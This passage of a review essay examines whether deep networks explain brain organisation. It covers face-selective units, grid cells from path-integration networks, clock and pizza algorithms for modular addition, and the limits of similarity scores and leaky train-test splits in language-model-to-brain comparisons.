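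Which units counted as selective also depended heavily on the localiser, the set of images used to identify them. When Dipani and Ratan Murty replaced the grey pictures with frames from colour videos, they found very different sets of units in the same layers. In people, selective regions are much more stable across localisers.

The mismatch with the brain remained with either localiser and at every threshold tested. It also remained when each voxel was matched, without a localiser, to the unit that best tracked its responses to 485 other photographs. With this matching, the median shortfall was 0.22 to 0.26 for average responses and 0.50 to 0.68 for RSA.

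Some of the differences are easy to interpret. Face-selective units exaggerated the difference between human and animal faces, and body-selective units were very sensitive to whether limbs were visible. People in a scene strongly suppressed the human scene area but had less effect on scene-selective units. Dipani and Ratan Murty formed these hypotheses from one person and one network, then tested them on new photographs, seven other people and ten other networks. They found little evidence for another hypothesis, that networks and brains treat human and animal bodies differently.

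Removing the selective units from a layer also barely reduced how well a linear model could predict the corresponding brain region from it, while the selective units alone predicted the region much less well than the full layer. The information that predicts a category region therefore seems to be spread widely across the layer.

### Selectivity without face labels

In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Jacob Prince, George Alvarez and Talia Konkle argue that selectivity for a category doesn't require a task specific to that category. They trained a network on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures without labels. Their training method rewards the network for giving two distorted copies of a picture the same code and for keeping the dimensions of the code independent. The network learns to distinguish each picture from all the others, and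 nothing in the objective refers to faces.

The network nevertheless developed units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words, and these groups had different functions. Prince and colleagues silenced one group at a time and tested how well the network's output could still be used to name objects. The ten categories that depended most on the face units, which included dog breeds and seat belts, lost an average of 53 percentage points of accuracy. Silencing the scene units instead raised their accuracy by 2 points. This resembles the separation that Dobs and colleagues found in their dual-task network, but Prince and colleagues did not test whether their network could tell one person from another.

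They also used the face-selective units to predict how one part of the human face area responded to the same 515 photographs. They allowed only a few weights, all positive, so that the fit could not turn a scene unit into a face unit by reversing its sign. The predictions correlated with the real responses at 0.58, compared with 0.32 for a network trained to recognise 3,372 people. The face network was at a disadvantage because it had trained only on faces, while the photographs showed scenes and objects of every kind. Prince and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how well their network explains responses to different faces. They cite recordings from 33 patients in which features learned from ImageNet matched groups of face-selective neurons better than face-recognition features did, even when all the pictures were of faces.

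Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, report a closer match than Dipani and Ratan Murty do. Using 40 kinds of picture chosen to test known preferences, they compared fMRI responses from 32 people with the responses of eight networks trained without labels. The face-selective units' average response to each kind of picture correlated with the face area's at 0.73, or 0.59 with faces left out. For scenes, the corresponding figures were 0.93 and 0.83. Like the face area, the face-selective units responded more to round objects than to angular ones, more to animals than to inanimate objects, and more to objects that look like faces than to similar objects that don't. The human face area also responds more to cartoon faces and eyes than to objects, but only one network did so for cartoon faces, and three responded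 less to eyes than to objects.

The two studies are compatible because Janini and Cichy averaged over about 130 pictures of each kind, while Dipani and Ratan Murty compared responses to single photographs. A network can have the right broad preferences and still rank individual pictures differently. Learning without labels seems enough to produce most of the broad preferences, but it doesn't reproduce the detailed responses that people share.

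### What remains of the face explanation

Whether face recognition explains the face area depends on which property is being explained. A preference for faces appears after so many kinds of training that the likelihood ratio for face recognition is close to 1. None of the 35 networks showed the area's detailed responses, so those responses can't yet support any task as the explanation. The existence of a separate face system is harder to judge, because Prince and colleagues found functional separation without training on identity but didn't test whether it extends to recognising individuals.

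The optimisation explanation holds up best for the face inversion effect. Dobs and colleagues found the effect in networks that learned to tell faces apart, but not in one that only learned to detect them. The mismatch in detailed responses and the contrastive result don't change that comparison.

Contrastive learning is also somewhat related to face recognition, because ImageNet contains many people and a network that must distinguish every picture has to distinguish pictures of different people. Prince and colleagues predict that such training would produce good recognition of individuals if it included enough faces. If they are right, the explanation would still be optimisation, but for a task broader than face recognition, as Dobs and colleagues' result with cars already suggested. In *Testing the Possible Origins of Category Selectivity in the Brain*, Zheng, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024)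 describe the alternative possibility that faces, bodies and places have special regions because they serve different later processes, such as social cognition and navigation.

### What grid cells do

A grid cell fires whenever an animal is at any of a set of points that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Grid cells are found in the medial entorhinal cortex, which supplies input to the hippocampus, where place cells typically fire at one or a few locations. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, list four facts that a theory should explain:

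- The firing pattern of each cell is hexagonal.
- Cells form modules, and within a module the patterns have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another.
- An animal has several modules with different spacings.
- Partner cells fire on the same lattice, but only when the animal faces a particular direction.

Path integration means tracking one's position from one's own movements, as a sailor does without landmarks. If $g(x)$ is the pattern of activity at position $x$, the brain needs a rule $f$ that updates the pattern after a movement $\Delta x$:

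$$g(x+\Delta x) = f\big(g(x), \Delta x\big).$$

A corridor with 60 positions shows why a grid code suits this. Three modules that repeat every 3, 4 and 5 positions need only 12 cells between them, yet each position activates a different combination. Place cells that each fire at one location would need 60. Counting positions and cells from zero, the active cells at position 17 are number 2 in the first module, 1 in the second and 2 in the third. A step forward from any position moves every module on by one cell, so the code for position 18 is 0, 2 and 3. Cells with randomly scattered locations could also cover the corridor with fewer than 60 cells, but the brain would have to learn separately how each step changes each combination.

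Experiments on animals support the link between grid cells and path integration: when researchers disrupted grid cells in mice while leaving other spatial cells intact, the mice became worse at path integration. The dispute is about whether optimising a system for path integration explains why the brain's code for location takes the form of a grid.

### Networks that developed grids

In 2018 Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained recurrent networks, which carry activity over from one moment to the next, to calculate position from a record of velocity. Some units developed grid-like patterns, though often square ones. That year Andrea Banino and colleagues reported grid-like units in one layer of a larger network, where training randomly silenced half the units at a time. Later critics found these patterns no more grid-like than smoothed noise.

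Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, offered a mathematical account of the hexagonal pattern. Their networks did not output coordinates. They had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each of which had a peak of activity at one location and a trough around it. According to the theory, the network's units adopt the spatial wavelength that is strongest in these targets. In one dimension, the strength of a wave with frequency $k$ in such a target is

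$$\tilde f(k) = \alpha_E\sigma_E\, e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2} - \alpha_I\sigma_I\, e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2},$$

where $\alpha_E$ and $\sigma_E$ are the height and width of the peak, and $\alpha_I$ and $\sigma_I$ are those of the trough. Without the trough, the strongest frequency is $k=0$, so nothing repeats. With a trough twice as wide as the peak and half as strong, the strongest frequency is about $0.96/\sigma_E$. A peak 12 cm wide then gives a wavelength of about 78 cm. In two dimensions, waves of this length can run in any direction. If activity can't be negative, the theory favours combining three of them at 60 degrees to one another, which makes a hexagonal lattice.

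### A sweep of 11,000 networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration, varying the architecture, training method and form of the output. Most learned to track position to within 10 cm, but few developed possible grid cells, even though a network counted as having them if a single unit passed the threshold. The sweep also concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grid cells, so it probably overestimated how common grid cells are.

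Whether grids formed depended on the form of the output. Networks trained to output coordinates did not develop grids, nor did networks whose simulated place cells had a simple peak without a trough. Grids appeared with a particular peak-and-trough target called a difference of softmaxes. The earlier papers had described a slightly different target, a difference of Gaussians with equal heights, but their code used the softmax version. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target the papers described, no grids formed.

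Even the successful networks lacked important features of the brain's system. Each developed only one grid module, and the width of the target set its spacing. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells several locations and varied sizes, as real place cells have, the networks still tracked position well but developed no grids.

Linear predictivity had not revealed these problems. Aran Nayebi and colleagues had reported that networks of this kind predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex nearly as well as another mouse's activity did. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these scores rose with the number of effective dimensions in a network's activity. They suspect that more dimensions inflate a network's score in a linear fit, much as wider layers can, though they caution that a correlation is not strong evidence for this.

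### The reply and the counter-reply

Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory already predicted which targets would produce grids. According to *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), Sorscher's group also argued that grids were robust to the target's width and could form with simple peaks, and provided new code to demonstrate this.

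Schaeffer and colleagues tested both points. The reply had varied the width only from 11 to 13 cm. When they varied it from 8 to 20 cm, grids often disappeared, even in networks as large as the reply's. The new code did produce lattices from simple peaks, but the lattices were square and depended on a different architecture and on randomly silencing units at a high rate. Reducing that rate removed the lattices without harming path integration. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues still conclude that networks trained to path integrate with non-negative activity develop hexagonal grids.

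The two sides agree on more of the mathematics than the tone of their dispute suggests, and both accept that the spatial frequencies in the target matter. Schaeffer and colleagues object to presenting the result as a consequence of path integration. Their argument is strong because Sorscher and colleagues had themselves obtained grids from simple networks that received no velocity signal, which suggests that something other than path integration produces the pattern.

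### What path integration adds

That argument applies to the hexagonal pattern of single cells but not to the arrangement of a whole module. Dorrell and Whittington point out that networks trained on peak-and-trough targets without path integration produce two groups of lattices, rotated about 30 degrees from each other, whereas grid cells in a real module all have the same orientation. When the network must also path integrate, its lattices share one orientation.

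If the only aim were to encode position, a shared orientation would be a drawback, because if one cell can't distinguish two locations, no other cell in the module can either. Rotating some of the lattices would make the code more informative, but it would break the simple rule for updating position after a step.

Dorrell and Whittington compared the best codes for a small number of neurons under different requirements. With a linear measure of quality, a code's score keeps rising as it moves already distinct positions further apart, while with a nonlinear measure the score rises mainly when the code separates positions that are still confused.

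| Measure of quality | Encoding position only | Also path integrating |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several scattered locations | Several modules of grid cells |

With more neurons than positions, place cells are best in all four cases. Path integration is therefore necessary but not sufficient for grid modules in this comparison, which fits the results of the 2022 sweep. Only two models, one from Dorrell and colleagues and one from Schaeffer's group, have produced several modules without having them built in, and both use the same nonlinear measure.

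No optimised model yet explains all four facts. The models with several modules don't include the partner cells that also respond to direction. Standard recurrent networks must learn how to use velocity, but they seem to do so differently from the brain. In some of them, units with striped firing patterns perform the path integration, and the network can track position without its grid cells. Tianhao Chu and colleagues explained in 2025 that these networks split the problem into two one-dimensional ones, and that grids then form from the stripes because the training objective favours grids. In the brain, measured connections between grid cells and their partners fit a circuit in which these cells update the position estimate.

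### How often a property appears, and where it comes from

The grid-cell dispute suggests two checks for any optimisation explanation. One is to measure what share of reasonable settings produces the property. In an invented example, 80% of path-integrating networks develop grids when trained with one special target, and 1% do with any other. A researcher who uses only the special target will report that grids are common. In a sweep across targets, grids appear in 8.9% of networks if a tenth of them use the special target, and in 40.5% if half do. The share therefore means little until researchers decide which settings are plausible for the brain.

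The explanation could still hold if only a small share of settings work, because, as Dorrell and Whittington say, the brain could simply use those settings. They consider the mismatch between the target's trough and recordings from place cells more serious, because the recordings are independent evidence about which settings are realistic.

The other check is whether the researchers' choices already built in the property. One way to test this is to remove the task and keep everything else the same. Without path integration, the hexagonal patterns remain, so the training target accounts for them, but their common orientation disappears, so it depends on the task. Similarly, the preference for faces remains without the task of identifying people, but the inversion effect disappears.

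Explanations can also be tested under new conditions, since researchers can't have chosen their settings to fit results they haven't seen. The grid spacing in Sorscher and colleagues' networks isn't a prediction, because the programmer sets it through the target. Theories of path integration, however, almost always predict a densely packed lattice in three-dimensional space, but recordings from animals moving in three dimensions show grid cells with irregularly scattered firing locations.

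## Can two systems share a representation and compute differently?

Nobody knows how a brain area computes its responses, so brain data alone can't settle whether a shared representation is good evidence of a shared mechanism. Small networks trained on arithmetic provide a better test, because researchers have worked out much of how they work.

### Two ways to add on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so with 12 numbers, 8 + 6 is 2. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add in this way with 59 numbers. Many of the networks learned to place the numbers on circles, although only about a third of those with one layer met a strict test for this. If there are $p$ numbers, the position of number $a$ on a circle is

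$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p},$$

where the whole number $k$, the circle's frequency, sets the spacing. With 12 numbers and $k=1$, neighbours are 30 degrees apart, so 2 sits at 60 degrees and 3 at 90.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described one way to add on such a circle, now called the clock algorithm. It adds the two angles, so 60 and 90 degrees give 150 degrees, which is the position of 5. The network has coordinates to work with instead of angles, so it must multiply them:

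$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb,$$

with a similar formula for the sine. Attention, a component that weights each input by numbers computed from the inputs themselves, makes this multiplication possible.

Zhong and colleagues found a second method, the pizza algorithm, which averages the two positions:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

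The midpoint of 2 and 3 lies inside the circle at 75 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 150 degrees, again the position of 5. The method also works for numbers that are far apart, such as 1 and 9, at 30 and 270 degrees. Their midpoint lies at 330 degrees, which doubles to 660 degrees, the same direction as 300 degrees, the position of 10. Doubling an angle doesn't require multiplying the inputs, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and ordinary units can compute absolute values.

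Both algorithms then score every possible answer $c$ and choose the highest. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out how the scores differ:

$$\text{clock: } \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad \text{pizza: } \Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers lie opposite each other. For example, the midpoint of 0 and 6 is the centre, so there is no direction to double. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is also the centre, although 0 + 6 and 1 + 7 have different answers.

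A network can compensate with circles of other frequencies. With 12 numbers and $k=2$, 0 and 6 share a position, so when the network adds them, the method narrows the answer to 0 or 6. No other circle can determine which is correct, because 0 and 6 are either together or opposite at every frequency. Extra circles work better with 59 numbers, because no two are ever exactly opposite. One of the networks used circles with $k$ = 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 26, the midpoint is only 0.03 from the centre of the first circle, but 0.53 and 0.34 from the centres of the other two.

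### Removing all but one circle

Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention to one with fixed attention, which can't use attention to multiply its inputs. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, so their input representations would have looked much alike in a comparison. The researchers then deleted all but one circle from each network's input representation.

The fixed-attention network's accuracy dropped to zero at certain differences between the two numbers, as the pizza algorithm predicts, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores on each isolated circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. The two networks therefore responded differently to the same intervention, which is better evidence that they compute differently than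 any difference in their activity would be.

Networks with more attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, while those with wider layers tended to learn the pizza algorithm. Small changes in settings could therefore change the algorithm even when the training data and accuracy stayed the same.

### One algorithm or two

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed that the networks learn two different algorithms. They examined hundreds of trained networks, including a pizza network and a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues. They grouped the units in the first layer after attention by frequency and looked at the shape that each group's inputs formed. If a clock network had already added the angles by that layer, the shape should have been a circle. In both kinds of network it was a filled disc, as expected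 from the pizza algorithm, and two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation. The clock networks' units also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

This is good evidence against the original description of the clock networks. It is weaker evidence that the two kinds of network compute in the same way throughout, because it relies mainly on the shape of their activity. It doesn't explain why deleting circles made one network, but not the other, fail at certain differences. To find out, researchers could delete or alter the same groups of units in both networks and compare the errors.

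McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that whether networks compute differently depends on the level of description. They compare the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to find a number from its remainders. For example, the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In a similar but approximate way, each frequency in a network narrows the sum to a set of candidates, and several frequencies together pick out one.

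The number of frequencies needed for a clear answer provably grows only with the logarithm of $p$, and the trained networks followed this pattern. On this account, the clock and the pizza are two implementations of one abstract algorithm, much as two programs can search a road network in the same order while storing their lists differently. Knowing the abstract algorithm is enough to predict how many frequencies a network will need, but not whether it will fail on numbers that lie opposite each other. Anyone who claims that two systems share a mechanism therefore has to state the level of detail at which they are supposed to match.

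### Combining shuffles

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied a broader family of tasks called group operations. One of them concerns the 120 ways to rearrange five cards. The network receives two shuffles, $a$ and $b$, and must name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both. According to Chughtai and colleagues, it assigns each shuffle a matrix $\rho$, multiplies the matrices for $a$ and $b$, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

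$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big),$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The sum is largest when $c$ is the correct answer, because the three matrices then cancel to the identity matrix. The clock algorithm is the special case in which the matrices are rotations.

Several basic sets of matrices can represent these shuffles. One shows only whether a shuffle amounts to an odd or even number of swaps. Another, called the standard set, uses four-by-four matrices. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed most closely, removing the activity for the product of the standard matrices raised the error from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the activity for the odd-or-even set raised it only to 0.0009.

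Across 50 training runs that differed only in their random start, networks varied in which sets they learned and how many. Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguish weak universality, in which all networks draw on a common family of solutions, from strong universality, in which they all learn the same features and circuits. Their results support the weak form and count against the strong one.

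Even the common family is open to dispute. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), by Dashiell Stander and colleagues, gives a different explanation of networks trained on the same task, in which each unit helps to establish whether the combined shuffle belongs to a particular set, such as the shuffles that move the top card to third place. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that both accounts describe individual units correctly but leave out how the units combine. Two research groups could therefore reach different mechanisms for the same small networks, even with access to every weight.

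### The same function with different representations

Conversely, systems with the same function can have very different representations. In the two-layer linear network discussed earlier, inserting an invertible matrix $M$ and its inverse between the weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ changes the hidden activity for an input $x$ from $W_1x$ to $MW_1x$ but leaves the output the same.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out everything such networks can do without losing accuracy. A hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as the next layer ignores or cancels it. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange the hidden patterns for a set of items in the shape of an elephant. They did something similar in a nonlinear network that recognised handwritten digits, without changing its answer for any training image.

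Simulations with linear networks compared pairs that computed the same function with pairs that computed different ones. Linear predictivity depended more on whether the networks carried unneeded information than on whether their functions matched. RSA scores drifted unpredictably when either network was free to carry such information. High and low scores were therefore both poor evidence of whether two networks computed the same function.

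Networks do often have similar representations in practice, so something must restrict the freedom. Braun and colleagues show that good performance on new data doesn't do so, and neither does resistance to noise in the inputs. Resistance to noise in the weights does. With suitably scaled noise, and ignoring constants, the expected error grows with

$$\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2,$$

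where $X$ contains the inputs. Noise in the second layer's weights does more damage when the hidden activity is large, and noise in the first layer's weights does more damage when the second layer's weights are large. In a chain of two weights, $m$ and $1/m$, with an input of 1, the sum is $m^2 + 1/m^2$. It equals 2 at $m=1$ and about 100 at $m=10$. The networks with the smallest sum all have the same hidden distances, and the task data determine those distances.

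Braun and colleagues suggest that brains and artificial networks may be alike partly because both benefit from tolerating errors in their connections. If so, alignment would be evidence of a shared constraint as well as a shared task. But they proved the result only for linear networks, and the experiments with nonlinear networks tested a few specific ways of rearranging the activity.

### One skull, two networks

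*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a more striking example. It compares two networks that produce the same picture of a skull by taking each pixel's position and outputting its colour. One came from Picbreeder, a project in which people bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. Kumar and colleagues trained the other to produce the same picture using ordinary gradient descent. Since the inputs are just positions, the researchers could also display each hidden unit's activity as a picture and compare the networks unit by unit.

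The two networks' outputs matched, but their internal representations differed greatly. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect each other. The evolved network came closer to what they call a unified factored representation, which has one component for each concept and little interference between components. Changing the evolved network's weights could vary a concept in the picture much more cleanly than changing the trained network's weights.

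The "evolution in silico" argument usually uses gradient descent as a substitute for evolution. If the two processes build different internal structures for the same behaviour, a trained network may be a poor guide to the structure evolution would produce. However, the Picbreeder network evolved without a fixed target, whereas the trained network had to reproduce a particular picture. The difference could therefore come from the target rather than from gradient descent, and Kumar and colleagues expect evolution towards a fixed target to produce fractured representations too. They also hypothesise that large models have such representations, but a network that draws a single picture is weak evidence for this.

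### Simple features dominate the scores

Similarity scores can also miss part of what a network computes. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network that learned to output two independent yes-or-no features of its input. The easy feature was whether a weighted sum of the inputs passed a threshold, and the hard one was a highly nonlinear combination of the inputs. The network got both features right every time on new data, but the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation in the layer just before the output, while the hard one explained only about 5%.

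RSA gives the most weight to features that produce large differences in activity. Take just these two features, treat them as independent and evenly split, and compare squared distances. A network that represents both would then have an RSA score of

$$\frac{50}{\sqrt{50^2+5^2}} \approx 0.995$$

with a network that represents only the easy feature, and of about 0.10 with one that represents only the hard feature. The trained networks showed the same kind of imbalance. Those trained on both features looked very similar to those trained only on the easy one. In some comparisons, networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less like each other than like networks trained on easier tasks.

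One cause of the gap is that networks usually learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that no linear map can convert into one another. For example, a network can divide up the inputs in any of several ways to detect that exactly one of two conditions holds. Two networks may therefore compute the same feature with activity that has little in common.

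The same bias could affect comparisons with brains. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that it may help explain why different architectures predict brain data about equally well, since all of them represent the easy features strongly. The bias also complicates using another person's brain as the standard for models. If two people compute something important in incompatible ways, neither brain predicts that part of the other, and a model can reach the standard without computing it. It is unknown whether brains have the same bias, but if they do, explaining most of their variance "might not be much of an achievement", according to an earlier paper from the group, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024).

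### Matched interventions

A claim of shared mechanism needs evidence about what the activity does. Lampinen and colleagues call a pattern of activity a representation only if one can reliably decode information from it and if changing it alters behaviour in the expected way. The same idea can be extended to two systems. Let $f_A(x; i)$ be the output of system A for input $x$ after intervention $i$, such as deleting a group of units. A rule $\tau$ translates each intervention on A into one on B. The systems share a mechanism, at the level of detail that the interventions cover, if

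$$f_A(x;\, i) \approx f_B\big(x;\, \tau(i)\big)$$

for new inputs and new interventions. Researchers have to fix the rule in advance and keep it simple, or they could adjust it until any two systems matched.

This test gives different results from similarity scores. Changing the hidden activity of the original linear network by $\delta$ has exactly the same effect as changing that of the altered network by $M\delta$. The two networks therefore perform the same computation in different coordinates, and they pass the test even if their RSA score is low. The networks that Zhong and colleagues compared both place numbers on circles, but they fail the test because they make different errors when only a single circle is kept.

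A few successful interventions are not enough to establish how a network computes. Stander and colleagues had supported their account of the shuffle networks with interventions, but when Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network to which the account could not apply, the results went in the same direction. Interventions are most useful when rival mechanisms would produce different effects, and researchers should predict how large each effect will be. They can rarely make such precise changes in brains, so they have had to rely on metamers and benchmark scores as indirect evidence.

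Wu and colleagues also used a stricter check, writing programs that use an explanation of a network to guarantee a minimum accuracy without trying every input. If the explanation is incomplete, the guarantee is usually poor. They applied this check to 100 networks trained on the five-card task from different random starts. Programs based on the sets-of-shuffles account could not guarantee any accuracy for any of the networks. Programs based on Wu and colleagues' own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to test every input. Inspection showed that many of the other networks departed from this account. However, a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the program may rely on needlessly cautious assumptions.

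These results limit how far an interpretation of one model applies to another. In the shuffle task, an explanation that Wu and colleagues had verified for some networks failed for many others with the same architecture. If strong universality held, as in the boldest reading of Olah and colleagues' hypothesis, an explanation of one network would fit the rest. An interpretation can still save work by suggesting which features to look for and which interventions to try, but researchers have to repeat the test in each new model.

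## Language models and the human language network

Language is a separate test of these views because no other species has it. Researchers have no monkey recordings to compare with models, and no second lineage that evolved language independently. A model trained only on text also shares little of human experience, since it has no eyes, body or needs. Any resemblance to the brain is therefore surprising, although less so than it first appears, because people wrote the text it learned from.

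### From words to brain responses

*Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) describes the language network as a set of connected areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left. These areas respond to speech, writing and sign, but much less to other kinds of input, and damage to them impairs language. Researchers usually locate them in each person by comparing responses to sentences with responses to strings of nonwords.

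To compare a model with this network, researchers mostly use linear predictivity. They give the model the same text that people read or hear, and use one layer's activity to predict the response of each voxel, electrode or magnetic sensor. Each fMRI image covers several words, so researchers add up or average the model's activity across those words, or keep only the last word's.

The best-known study of this kind, *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021), tested 43 models against three sets of brain recordings: fMRI from people reading short passages, fMRI from people listening to stories, and electrode recordings from people reading single sentences. GPT2-XL, a model trained to predict the next word, did best and explained all of the explainable variation in one set. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict the brain recordings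 better. Even untrained models did surprisingly well, which suggested that their architecture was brain-like before training. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that "predictive processing fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms in the human brain".

This is an optimisation explanation, with next-word prediction as the task. It holds only if models that predict better also fit brain data better, and if training on other objectives does not produce the same fit.

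### Prediction or generally useful features

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, accept the correlation but dispute the inference. They suggest that predicting words is one of many ways to discover features that are useful for language in general, and that these features explain the fit to the brain. They took 97 representations from word vectors, language models, translation models and programs that label grammar, and measured how well each one predicted brain responses. The responses came from five people who had each listened to about five hours of podcast stories in a scanner.

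| Property of the representation | Correlation with brain fit |
|---|---|
| Predicts the next word | 0.85 |
| Predicts the other 96 representations | 0.86 |
| Predicts features of an English-to-German translation model | 0.78 |

All three correlations probably arise because rich representations of language are useful for many purposes. The 2021 study's reasoning, applied to the last row, would imply that the brain processes English in order to translate it into German, which none of the participants spoke fluently.

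Antonello and Huth also compared the layers of a single model. Later layers of GPT-2 were better at predicting the next word, but the fit to brain responses peaked 60% to 80% of the way through the model and then dropped sharply. In the smaller of two versions, the last layer explained nothing in the brain responses that the ninth of its twelve layers did not. This counts against the idea that the brain's responses contain next-word predictions like those in the last layer. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the brain's objective is prediction, because most of the processing in a system trained to predict may use representations that are not themselves predictions. Antonello and Huth call this second idea vague, and they do not consider their results evidence against prediction in the brain.

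Later studies suggest that a layer's skill at prediction does not fully explain how well it fits brain activity, but they disagree about whether intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions the layer's activity uses, is a better guide. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) reports that intrinsic dimension tracks brain fit more closely than skill at prediction does. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), models predicted brain responses in Chinese, English and French, but neither skill at prediction nor intrinsic dimension matched the rise and fall of brain fit across layers.

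Behaviour raises a similar problem. People read unexpected words more slowly, so a model that predicts as people do should predict their reading times. According to *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026), several studies found that larger models, which are better at predicting text, are worse at predicting reading times. Optimising the models further for text prediction, the supposed task, makes them less human-like in this respect, much like the more accurate vision networks that Linsley and colleagues tested.

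### How a test can leak its answers

The correlation itself is also in doubt for the recordings used in 2021. Schrimpf and colleagues assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from the same passage could end up in both. Brain responses a few seconds apart resemble each other partly because the signal changes slowly, and a model can use this similarity to predict responses without representing any language.

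Suppose a voxel gives these responses (the numbers are invented) to three passages of four sentences each. The third sentence of each passage is the test sentence.

| Passage | Sentences 1, 2 and 4 (training) | Average of these | Sentence 3 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 9, 8 | 8.3 | 9 |
| B | 3, 2, 4 | 3.0 | 3 |
| C | 5, 6, 5 | 5.3 | 6 |

A "model" given only the passage each sentence belongs to will predict the average response for that passage, and so explain 95% of the variation in the test responses. If the researcher instead holds out all of passage C, the same model has no relevant training data and will do no better than chance.

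Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, built a model that represents sentences or words as similar when they occur close together in time and contains no information about their content. With random train-test splits, it predicted brain activity at least as well as GPT2-XL in all three data sets. When they held out whole passages, sentences or stories, its score fell to zero. GPT2-XL's score also fell but stayed significantly higher.

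The leak also changed which models and layers looked best. For the passages, layers that scored well with random splits tended to score badly with proper ones (correlations from −0.60 to −0.86, depending on how activity was combined across words). With proper splits, models that process text only from left to right no longer consistently outperformed bidirectional or recurrent models. Among models that use context, next-word prediction performance no longer correlated significantly with brain fit in any of the three data sets.

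### What simpler features explain

Removing the leak leaves a real but smaller score. To find out what lies behind it, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, added simple features one at a time and measured how much of GPT2-XL's success they accounted for:

$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{simple}+\text{GPT}} - R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{GPT}}}.$$

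In the first of two experiments with passages, GPT2-XL alone explained 3.15% of the variation in the average voxel, before noise correction. Sentence length and position in the passage together explained 1.47%, and adding GPT2-XL to these simple features raised the total to 3.40%. This increase of 1.93 percentage points is 61% of what GPT2-XL explained alone, and the simple features accounted for the other 39%.

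| Features included | Share of GPT2-XL's score, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Plus a fixed vector for each word | 81% | 90% |
| Plus different vectors for different senses of a word | 86% | 93% |
| Plus sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

For an untrained GPT2-XL, sentence length and position accounted for 98% of the score in one experiment and 100% in the other. The network's nonlinear units tend to give positive outputs even with random weights, so their activity summed over a sentence is larger for longer sentences. The network also adds a position signal to every word. An untrained network therefore encodes both features without any bias towards brain-like processing.

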